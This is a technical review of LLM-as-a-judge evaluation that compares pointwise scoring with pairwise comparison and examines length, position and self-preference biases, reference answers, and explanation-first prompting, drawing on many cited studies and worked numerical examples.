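Side-by-side comparison strengthened a style bias here, rather than only revealing one that scores had hidden. However, the result covers only two judges, both now old, one distractor and a criterion that a program can check. Formatting instructions also give a pointwise judge something definite to score, such as whether an answer uses bullet points, which doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounds. With a vague criterion such as helpfulness, a judge could reasonably treat a confident tone as part of the quality, and the pointwise format might protect less against this bias.

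### What pairwise judging gains

Comparing answers side by side makes a judge more sensitive to real differences as well as to distractors. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In the pointwise format, GPT-5 could use any score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values across the study and gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of the pairs. In the pairwise format, it declared a tie in 3.9%.

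GPT-5 could detect a difference in most of those pointwise ties when it compared the two answers side by side. On the 3,662 tied pairs where the dataset's reference scores favoured one answer, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart. Across all the pairs, the two formats' accuracy was closer when both picked a winner, at 75.2% for pointwise and 81.1% for pairwise, so most of the pairwise format's advantage came from having fewer ties.

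How a developer should handle ties depends on how harmful a wrong label is. *PersEvalBench* (2026) reports results on 403 pairs in which one response uses a person's history appropriately and the other doesn't. Averaged over five judges, scores from 1 to 5 ranked 63.0% of the pairs correctly, tied 35.9% and ranked 1.1% wrongly. Pairwise judging was correct 89.0% of the time and chose the same response in both orders on 90.5% of pairs. If the pairwise judges always picked a winner, each inconsistent pair includes one correct verdict and one wrong one, so the results of requiring agreement between the orders can be calculated from these figures.

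| Labels per 1,000 pairs | Correct | Wrong | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, ties discarded | 630 | 11 | 359 |
| Pairwise, one order | 890 | 110 | 0 |
| Pairwise, both orders must agree | 842 | 63 | 95 |

Pointwise judging gives the fewest labels, but under 2% of them are wrong, compared with 11% for a single pairwise verdict and 7% when both orders must agree. A developer with plenty of cheap pairs might prefer it for training data, but someone comparing two similar models would lose much of the evidence. The pairs it discards are also mostly close ones, where a reward model has the most to learn.

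*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) is an example of the second situation. The researchers were trying to detect small changes in the values that a model's answers express. Pairwise judging gave win rates of 55–65%, while scores from 0 to 10 were almost unrelated to how strongly they had steered the model. They chose pairwise judging even though they cited the finding that it is more vulnerable to style, and they randomized the order, took three votes per comparison and checked length separately.

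Pairwise judging also makes different judges agree more about which models are better. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separates the variation in scores that reflects differences between models, σ²(s), from the variation that arises because particular judges favour particular models, σ²(sj). With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of a ranking approaches

σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sj))

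Adding more questions can't raise this ceiling, because it doesn't change how the judges' preferences differ. On MT-Bench, with a generic rubric scored from 0 to 5, the ceiling was 0.600 for a panel of nine judges and 0.798 for the six current ones. Pairwise judging raised it to 0.986, although that test covered only 11 systems. It also gave whichever answer came first an advantage of 8.6 percentage points, which averaging over both orders can offset.

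Reliability in this sense measures agreement between judges, not accuracy, so a bias that all the judges share increases it. Suppose σ²(s) is 1 and σ²(sj) is 0.25, so the ceiling is 0.80. Suppose also that every judge rewards long answers, and that some models write longer answers than others for reasons unrelated to quality. If this adds 1 to σ²(s), the ceiling rises to 0.89, although the ranking has become less accurate. Anand's result is therefore compatible both with pairwise judging detecting quality better and with it amplifying a preference the judges share.

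An outside standard of quality can help decide between these. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted to write at three quality levels, which an experienced attorney checked. Practising lawyers judged the documents for 30 tasks, both by comparison and with detailed rubrics. Comparisons matched the intended order much more closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 versus 0.150 for rubrics, and took less than half the time. AI graders showed the same pattern. These rubrics add up points for many separate criteria, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a single overall score. If the better documents were also longer, a preference for length would help a judge recover the intended order.

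### When scores and comparisons disagree

If scoring answers separately and comparing them side by side differed only in resolution, one format would sometimes give a tie where the other gives a winner, but the two would rarely give opposite winners. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of label for the same answers, written by the small model Alpaca-7B. GPT-3.5 scored each answer from 1 to 7 and separately compared the answers in pairs. The researchers recorded a tie when its verdict changed with the order of the answers. People labelled a smaller set of 500 pairs in the same two ways.

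Labels from scores and from comparisons disagreed on 58% of GPT-3.5's 42,000 pairs and 59% of the human ones. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format. For GPT-3.5, the scores tied but the comparison picked a winner in 29.7% of all pairs, and the comparison tied but the scores picked a winner in 19.4%. The two formats picked opposite winners in 8.9% of GPT-3.5's pairs and 14.2% of the human ones.

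Those reversals are a small share of all pairs but a large share of those where both formats picked a winner. GPT-3.5 picked a winner in both formats on only 23.2% of pairs, and its two choices contradicted each other on 38% of those. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 34%, and choosing at random would give 50%. Coarse scores can't cause reversals, as shown above, so they must come from random variation or from judging different things in the two formats. Random variation probably explains many of them, since the disputed answers were closer in quality than the others. But the human annotators' explanations suggest that their criteria changed too. In one case, annotators comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the denser answer by itself marked it down for not following the task.

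Length doesn't seem to have been responsible. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in average length between the preferred and rejected answers in the pairwise data, whether people or GPT-3.5 did the judging. But the answers were limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so their length couldn't vary much.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough estimate of how much coarse scoring scales contribute to conflicts between a judge's scores and its comparisons. It counted a conflict whenever the two gave different results, including a tie in only one format. With a five-point scale, Llama 3.1 70B had conflicts on 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o on 28.0%. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability, reduced these rates to 14.9% and 22.6%, which removed about a third of Llama's conflicts and a fifth of GPT-4o's. *FairJudge*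 (2026) instead trains a judge to make its scores and comparisons agree.

Finer scores may also bring back some of the bias that rounding hid. Wang and colleagues trained models on preference pairs chosen with each kind of score, then measured their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for answer length. With Llama 3.1 8B, the finer scores raised the raw win rate from 20.9% to 24.2%, but the adjusted one only from 19.1% to 20.5%. With Qwen2.5 7B, the gains were 3.7 and 1.7 points. The length adjustment removed more than half of the gain for both models. This is consistent with the models learning from the finer scores to write longer answers as well as better ones, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

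People can give either scores or comparisons, and the two formats can disagree, which also complicates the claim that pairwise judging agrees better with people. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate rose from 33.9% without selection to 39.2% with the score-trained reward model and 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people scored the answers instead, the score-trained model did better, with a gain of 5.0 points compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained one. When a pairwise judge matches pairwise human labels, some of that agreement may therefore come from the shared format, including any preference for style that comparison brings out in both the judge and people.

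### Circular preferences

A constant bias doesn't cause the circular preferences that pairwise judges sometimes show. If a judge adds a fixed bonus for length to each answer's quality and picks the higher total, its preferences are consistent, however large the bonus. A cycle requires random variation, an effect of position, or a judge that weighs the same feature differently depending on what it is comparing. If side-by-side comparison exaggerates whatever differs between two answers, we would expect this last kind of inconsistency.

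In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often cycles occur among sets of three models on AlpacaEval, averaging each comparison over both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent in 4.0% of cases when the three models differed widely in strength and in 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent in 21–23% of cases regardless of the gap, hardly better than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each comparison.

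Position bias was only one cause of the inconsistency. For the stronger judge, averaging over both orders reduced the inconsistency by 17–44% compared with using a random order. The cycles mostly disappeared when Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged over many prompts, and they found none in the overall results between models. Many leaderboards compare every model with one fixed baseline, and changing that baseline still changed the order of the models. Comparing every model with every other one raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

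Ties create a further kind of inconsistency, in which a judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C. Wang and colleagues found that most of the violations in their pairwise data had this form. This can happen without the judge being confused. If A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, each gap may be too small to notice while the combined gap is not. When the researchers added up the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie over both answer orders and chose the most likely result, the share of four-answer sets with any violation fell from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o. A reward model that assigns one number to each answer can't reproduce a cycle, so cycles mostly act as noise during training, but it can learn a constant bonus for length.

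### Length alone, and newer judges

Researchers could settle the question for length by padding an answer without adding content, having the same judge score the two versions separately and also compare them side by side, and then checking the unrounded scores against the pairwise probabilities. The recent studies of newer judges cover only parts of this experiment.

Norman and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between length and verdict, which makes a large, general length bias in current pairwise judges unlikely, at least on MT-Bench. But they had no pointwise condition, so their result doesn't show how the pairwise format affects length bias. A 2026 paper, *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines*, found that verbosity bias varied between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not suit another's. Its measure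 of style bias also varied widely, from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used both formats, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges and 50 repetitions for each of 29 tasks. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet the judges usually picked a winner when they compared the answers. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can exaggerate differences that barely exist. But the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the scores may equally have been too close to the top of the scale to show a difference. When the judges repeated the same comparison, 13.6% of their verdicts differed from the majority verdict, so some of the winners were due to chance.

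How much length and style bias matters depends on how often a judge has no better basis than style for choosing between two answers. Remeli and Hardt, in *Correct Looks Better*, had five judges compare answers from up to 27 models on five benchmarks with known correct answers. In 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial cues. When an answer repeated the same text over and over, the probability that a judge preferred it fell from 0.81 to 0.29. Repetition makes an answer longer, so these judges were not simply rewarding length. The effect of repetition disappeared when only one of the two answers was correct.

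The overall rankings remained close to those based on accuracy, with a rank correlation above 0.79, and correcting for style changed them little. For a weak judge on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, pairwise comparison gave a ranking error of 20%, while asking the judge whether each answer was correct gave 38.2%. However, Remeli and Hardt ranked models, and a ranking can average out errors on individual pairs. A reward model learns from the individual labels, including those from the 60% of pairs where correctness can't decide the verdict.

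## Does giving the judge a reference answer reduce bias?

A judge without a reference answer has to work out whether a response is right, and when it can't, it may rely on tone and length instead. A reference gives it something to check the content against. In the illustrative model from the first section, this would increase the quality gap d that the judge perceives without changing the weights on order, length and authorship. With d = 0.5 and a length term of −1, the judge picks the better but shorter answer 38% of the time. If a reference raises d to 2, the figure rises to 73%, even though the length term is still −1.

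That gain occurs only when one answer fits the reference better than the other. When both answers are right, d stays near zero, and the longer one still wins 73% of the time. Remeli and Hardt found that pairs with two right or two wrong answers are common. Higher accuracy with a reference is therefore weak evidence that a bias has shrunk, and most published results concern accuracy.

### Grading accuracy with and without a reference

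In an early test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions, in both orders. It called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt contained a reference. GPT-4 had written the reference itself without seeing the two answers, so the reference added no outside knowledge, but their mistakes couldn't influence it. Ten questions are too few to tell whether the difference between 6 and 3 is real. The test also didn't measure position bias, length bias or self-preference.

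In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave reference answers to three small Qwen3 judges. The questions came from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one reference for each question. The table shows the judges' accuracy with their reasoning mode switched off.

| Judge | Chat, without / with reference | Hard chat, without / with | Safety, without / with | Reasoning, without / with |
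|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0% / 57.1% | 44.5% / 45.8% | 47.8% / 49.7% | 51.5% / 50.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% / 91.6% | 46.6% / 49.6% | 71.6% / 67.9% | 65.8% / 74.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1% / 95.1% | 60.1% / 70.3% | 84.2% / 90.0% | 77.1% / 85.7% |

The largest judge improved in three categories and got worse in none. The smallest dropped seven points on ordinary chat and stayed close to 50% in the other categories, so it may not have been able to use the reference at all.

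These figures don't show whether position bias changed. Jayarao and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, so if the judge always picks a winner, a pair on which its verdict reverses adds one correct verdict and one wrong one. Suppose such a judge gets 50% of pairs right in both orders, gets 30% wrong in both, and reverses on the other 20%. Its accuracy is 60%. If those shares change to 55%, 15% and 30%, accuracy rises to 70%, about the gain of the 4B judge on hard chat, even though the judge reverses more often. The researchers measured that judge's position consistency on hard chat pairs (72.8%) only without a reference. Their test with padded answers had no reference condition either.

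A reference may also change how a pointwise judge uses its scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, a 2025 paper, examined 12 judges that scored single answers without a reference. Their scores varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most answers looking good in isolation. If a reference spreads the scores out, it will also break some of the ties that can hide a preference for a confident tone. The judge could then look more biased even as it becomes more accurate.

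### The claim that references suppress self-preference

In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B both to answer questions and to judge the answers. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and one answer to judge, and replied True or False. The researchers saw no significant self-preference and attributed this to the references.

The experiment can't show that the reference answer caused the low self-preference, because every prompt included one. The judges might have shown just as little self-preference without it.

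It could also have missed a moderate bias. The researchers used 100 questions from each of three datasets and report how well each judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators, but not whether its errors favoured the answer being judged. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the Llama judge had a κ of 0.69 on its own answers, 0.87 on Mistral's and 0.93 on GPT-3.5's. If errors ran equally in both directions, the first two figures correspond to six or seven disagreements in 100 on Llama's answers and six on Mistral's. The κ values differ more than these counts because κ falls faster with each error when nearly all the answers are right, as Llama's were. Any number of the six or seven disagreements could have favoured Llama.

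*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) separates self-preference from answer quality by using "gold judgments" as an outside standard. Badshah and Sajjad could have used their human labels the same way. To test their claim, they would have needed to count how often each judge accepted its own wrong answers as correct, and how often it accepted those of other models, with and without the reference.

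### Who wrote the reference

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, made that count and varied the source of the reference. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the six models then served as judges, with either no reference, a reference the judge had written itself, or one written by a person.

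The next table shows each judge's agreement with the annotators (κ) in the pairwise format, where one answer was correct and the other wrong. The first number in each cell covers questions the judge answered correctly as a candidate, and the second covers those it got wrong.

| Judge | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
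| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

In the pairwise format, using its own reference answer improved each of the five judges' agreement with the annotators on questions the judge could answer, but not on questions it couldn't. In the pointwise format, the effect was mixed. Human references raised every judge's agreement in both formats, partly because the annotators were given the same references and told to grade as if they were correct.

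Krumdick and colleagues used the pointwise verdicts to measure self-preference. On average, judges passed more of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers, whichever reference they had. The gap was particularly large when judges had no reference or one they had written themselves, and a human-written reference narrowed it. The researchers conclude that giving a judge its own reference makes self-preference worse than giving it no reference.

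Another explanation fits their numbers equally well. A judge's own wrong answers are all to questions it got wrong, while some of the other models' wrong answers are to questions it can solve. Suppose a judge passes 60% of wrong answers to questions it can't solve and 10% of wrong answers to those it can, no matter who wrote them. It would then pass 60% of its own wrong answers. If half of the other models' wrong answers are to questions it can solve, it would pass 35% of theirs. The gap would be 25 points without any self-preference, and a human reference would narrow it by helping most on the questions the judge can't solve. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises this objection to studies of self-preference in general, including those that check the judge against correct labels.

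A judge that writes its own reference may also repeat a mistake it made in the answer it is grading, and that wrong answer will then match the reference and pass. Krumdick and colleagues describe these references as the judge's "own responses to questions", so the judge may even have been comparing a text with itself. Favouritism and shared mistakes do the same damage to preference labels, but a correct reference would prevent only the damage from shared mistakes.

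### Wrong references

Reference answers can easily be wrong. GPT-4 wrote the references supplied with MT-Bench, and when Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 for maths and reasoning questions, they found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15. One of these is for a question about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, calculated an area of 0 and wrote that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3, so a judge that followed this reference would mark the correct answer wrong.

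Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a reference helps because it is correct or because a human wrote it. They used only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and pooled the results from all five judges. Agreement was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human reference and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer, which people had checked. The checked model answer therefore raised agreement about two thirds as much as the human reference did, and the margins of error for the two overlap. When people edited the human reference to make it wrong but keep its style, agreement fell to 0.21, well below the 0.46 without a reference. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not lower agreement, which was 0.50.

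Judges did not always follow the wrong references. In one case, the edited reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, but GPT-4o detected the swap and still accepted the correct answer. This helps when the reference is wrong, but it also means a reference doesn't fully replace the judge's prior beliefs.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study gave 13 judges factual questions, replaced the correct reference answer with a false one, and told the judges to grade against the reference. Half of the answers they graded matched the false reference and half matched the original. A judge that relied only on the reference would score 100%, and one that relied only on its own correct knowledge would score close to zero.

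Replacing the reference answers in SciQ, a set of science questions, with random ones of the same type lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 96.0% to 36.2% and GPT-4o's from 98.5% to 49.8%. Both judges often rejected an answer that matched the reference they were given. More plausible false references caused smaller drops, of 13 and 22 points. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, so the problem is much smaller in at least one newer judge. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave examples or spelled out the task did not solve the problem for the judges in general.

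The results are more encouraging for questions that the judge itself gets wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues took such questions from NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and compared the original reference with one that matched the judge's mistaken answer. Accuracy was nearly the same with either. The judges apparently followed the original reference even though it contradicted their own answers, perhaps because their beliefs were weaker on these questions. This fits the large gains from human references in *No Free Labels*.

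### Style and length in the reference

A reference could also introduce bias. A long reference makes the omissions in a short answer easy to see, so a judge might mark down a brief answer that is complete enough for the question. A judge might also reward an answer for sharing the reference's wording or layout. In the illustrative model, this would be another term, r·ΔR, where ΔR is how much more closely A resembles the reference in ways that don't affect quality. Like the length term, it would remain if the answers swapped places. If the judge wrote the reference, the judge's own answers would probably resemble it most, and the term would add to any self-preference.

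A literature search found no controlled test of whether a reference's style or length affects the verdict, and none that measured position or length bias in the same judge with and without a reference. Krumdick and colleagues infer from their checked GPT-4o references that correctness matters more than style, but each of their pairs had one correct and one wrong answer, and style has the least influence on such pairs.

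Some of their other results suggest that judges use more than surface resemblance. When the researchers picked the answer that shared more words and phrases with the human reference, using three standard overlap measures, agreement with the annotators was only 0.15 to 0.28. Models that compare the overall meaning of two texts reached at most 0.35. Every judge with a human reference did better than that, so the judges must have been checking the content to a large extent. Style could still have a smaller effect when the content doesn't make one answer clearly better.

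A direct test would need several correct references for each question, varying in length and style. The judge would compare the same two correct answers, one brief and one padded, once with each reference. If the padded answer won more often with long references than with short ones, the reference's length would be affecting the verdict.

### Questions without a single right answer

The case for references is strongest when a question has one right answer. When MT-Bench asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, a reference is only one good post among many, and a post about volcanoes isn't worse just because the reference describes beaches. The standard MT-Bench procedure supplies references for maths and reasoning but not for open-ended writing.

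References may still help outside maths. Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge gained ten points with a reference on hard chat pairs, a category that includes subtle trade-offs between correctness and style. But they caution that references are less reliable for open-ended or novel tasks, and the benefit depends on the quality of the single reference the judge sees. A developer using references for such tasks could write two good ones that differ in approach and judge each pair against both. If the verdict changes with the reference, the label reflects the choice of reference more than a difference between the answers.

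## Does asking an ordinary model to explain its verdict first reduce bias?

In chain-of-thought prompting, the developer asks an ordinary model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The developer hopes that a judge that has to state what each answer gets right and wrong will depend less on length, tone or order. Unlike a reference answer, this method gives the judge no new information about what a good answer contains.

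Developers have asked models to reason before giving a verdict since the early days of AI labelling. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic used labels from a model instead of people to train a chatbot to be harmless. The judge read a conversation, a written principle and two candidate responses, then picked the less harmful response. In the basic version, the researchers used the judge's probabilities for A and B as a soft label. In the chain-of-thought version, the judge first continued a line that began "Let's think step-by-step".

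In its reasoning, the judge usually named the option it considered better, so the probabilities it then gave were close to 0 or 1. The researchers considered these labels overconfident and clamped them, raising every probability below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowering every one above 0.6 to 0.6. A reward model fits a label by giving the two responses scores whose difference equals the logarithm of the odds. A label of 0.98 requires a difference of 3.9, while a clamped label of 0.6 requires only 0.4. Without clamping, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping doesn't correct bias, because a label that favours the wrong response still favours it afterwards.

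The chatbot trained on chain-of-thought labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained without them, but reasoning may not be the cause, since the researchers also used a different judge for that version. Lee and colleagues collected labels with and without a written rationale. They also tried self-consistency, which means sampling several rationales for the same pair and combining the verdicts. *HRLAIF* (2024) paired chain-of-thought with a separate method for countering position bias, so its designers apparently didn't expect reasoning to remove that bias.

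### Pairs designed to mislead the judge

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested explanations on 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't, so a biased judge should fail. One instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, while the other lists uses of AI in transport, medicine and finance. The judge has to pick one answer, so guessing would score 50%, and a score below that means the judge usually picks the better-looking answer.

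The table shows each judge's accuracy. The last two columns are for variants of a method called PRePair, explained below.

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise | Pairwise, brief explanation first | Control for PRePair | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 40.8% | 41.1% | 43.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | – | 29.8% | 38.6% | – | 44.2% |
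| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 50.5% | 61.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 63.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 77.1% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 83.1% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

All five judges with results in both formats did better in the pointwise one, by between 1.9 points (GPT-4o) and 16.3 points (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Coarse scores might explain the difference Tripathi and colleagues found, but they can't explain this one, because Jeong and colleagues compared fractional scores, each an average of the possible scores weighted by probability. Both prompts also contained the same rules, including one against answers that give more than the instruction asks for.

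On ordinary pairs, the pairwise format mostly did better. The four OpenAI judges agreed with people more often in that format on MT-Bench, although Llama 3.1 8B did better with pointwise scores there too. The MT-Bench scores were whole numbers, which put the pointwise format at a disadvantage. But on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, where the scores were fractional again, the OpenAI judges were still 3.6 to 12.3 points more accurate in the pairwise format. Seeing both answers therefore seems to help a judge on ordinary pairs and hurt it when someone has designed the worse answer to look good.

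Asking for a brief explanation had no consistent effect on the adversarial pairs. It raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B by 8.8 points and lowered that of GPT-4o-mini by 5.0. Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.9 points. (One table in the paper lists 61.4% as this model's plain pairwise accuracy, which would turn the gain into a fall of 11 points. That figure matches the pointwise result in all four categories of pair, so it is evidently a labelling mistake.)

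With only 319 pairs, several of these changes could be chance. The drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo is probably real, because it was larger when the researchers reworded the prompts. Accuracy then fell from 42.3% to 29.5%, a loss of 41 correct verdicts. Of these, 38 were in one category, in which the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction. Asking for an explanation had the opposite effect on Llama 2 70B, which gained 28 correct verdicts, 23 of them in the same category.

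### Explaining each answer separately

A judge can also describe a flaw correctly and still choose the worse answer. Jeong and colleagues read 100 wrong verdicts for which the judge had first listed the strengths and weaknesses of both answers. In 64 of them, the list accurately described the weaknesses of the worse answer. One task, for example, was to write a witty headline summarising an article about spinach. The judge wrote that "Spinach It To Win" might seem exaggerated, but still chose it. Two of the researchers did the reading, and they caution that their focus on flaws in the worse answer may have affected the count.

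PRePair prevents the judge from comparing the answers while it explains them. The judge first sees the instruction with only answer A and writes a short explanation that should identify critical drawbacks. It does the same for answer B in a separate call. A final prompt then shows both answers with both explanations and asks for a winner. On the pair about artificial intelligence, GPT-3.5 Turbo described the long list's breadth as a strength when it explained both answers together. When it explained them separately, it wrote that the list went beyond the single example requested, and it chose the vacuum cleaner answer.

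PRePair raised the average accuracy of six of the seven judges in the table from 59.5% to 70.6%. The paper reports this as a 24.48% improvement, which is the average of the judges' relative gains. The seventh judge, Llama 2 70B, also improved, but its accuracy of 44.2% was still worse than guessing.

The control condition helps to show where the improvement comes from. It uses the same instructions as PRePair and also delays the verdict to a separate step, but the judge sees both answers while it writes the explanations. For the six judges, the change of 11.1 points divides as follows:

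| Change to the procedure | Average effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask for a brief explanation before the verdict | −1.8 points |
| Also ask for critical drawbacks, and delay the verdict to a separate step | +4.9 points |
| Also hide the other answer during each explanation | +8.0 points |

The contents of the judge's prompt while it wrote therefore mattered more than whether it wrote anything. This fits the integer question from Zheng and colleagues, where GPT-4 copied a miscount from one of the answers in its prompt.

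What the judge writes before its verdict also affects its accuracy. Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for a brief explanation lowered its accuracy from 36.1% to 31.7%, but asking for a list of pros and cons raised it to 40.1%. When the judge first wrote evaluation criteria for the particular instruction, its accuracy was 53.9%, almost as high as with PRePair, and combining the two methods raised it to 58.3%. A short comparison may let the judge justify its first impression, while criteria or separate explanations direct its attention to the instruction.

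PRePair helps strong judges less. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.3 points, leaving it below the model's pointwise accuracy. On MT-Bench, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 3.1 points and GPT-4's by 2.6. All of these models are now old, and the adversarial pairs don't show whether length, tone or something else misled the judge. A developer still has to run the final prompt in both orders, but can reuse the explanations, so comparing all 45 pairs of ten answers takes only ten explanations.

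### The probabilities behind a score

Explanations also affect how strong a preference a label can record. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared keeping only the judge's most likely score, as most developers do, with taking the probability-weighted mean, which Lee and colleagues used as a reward.

Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 9, first without an explanation and then with one. The numbers are invented.

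| Answer | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no explanation | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.35 |
| B, no explanation | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 7 | 6.75 |
| A, after explanation | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 7 | 7.01 |
| B, after explanation | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 7 | 6.99 |

The most likely score is 7 in every row, so a developer who uses that score records a tie. Without an explanation, A's mean score is 0.60 points higher. After an explanation, the difference is only 0.02, because the judge is then almost certain to give both answers a 7. In a real judge, a gap that small could easily favour the wrong answer.

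Wang, Zhang and Choi found this narrowing in actual judges. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. The lost spread had contained information about which answer was better. When GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers, comparing the mean scores identified the better answer 72% of the time without an explanation and 64% with one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 69% and 60%.

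Across four judges and several prompt types, the mean of a judge's score distribution was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Removing the explanation raised the pointwise accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely score.

Small judges still benefited from explaining their verdicts first when they had to name a winner directly. In that format, Llama 3.1 8B got 74.2% of RewardBench right with an explanation and 68.6% without. GPT-4o did better without one on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%) but worse on MT-Bench (85.9% against 87.3%). On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, some of which come from LLMBar, an explanation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.8 points and raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 5.9. These results resemble those of Jeong and colleagues, who used some of the same pairs but different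 prompts.

### Position bias with and without an explanation

Wang, Zhang and Choi also measured position bias directly, by calculating how far the judgment of each pair moved when the answers swapped places. They averaged both this shift and its square. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, squaring leaves 1 unchanged but reduces 0.2 to 0.04, so the average of the squares mainly reflects large shifts.

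When GPT-4o named a winner on RewardBench, its average shift was 0.086 with an explanation and 0.087 without. The average squared shift was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without. A shift equals its square only when it is 0 or 1, so the two nearly equal averages with an explanation mean that almost all of that position bias came from complete reversals, on roughly 8% of pairs. Without an explanation, about the same total came from smaller shifts. The average squared shift was lower without an explanation in all 20 combinations of judge, dataset and response scale, although the difference was negligible when Llama 3.1 8B named a winner on MT-Bench.

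When a developer averages the judge's probabilities over both orders, a small shift between the orders matters less than a large one. If the judge gives the better answer a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the average of 0.78 still favours the right answer. If an explanation pushes these probabilities to 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, which favours neither answer. Averaging the probabilities is also more accurate than combining finished verdicts. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote an explanation and could declare a tie, combining its two verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities and then choosing the most likely verdict gave 73.1%.

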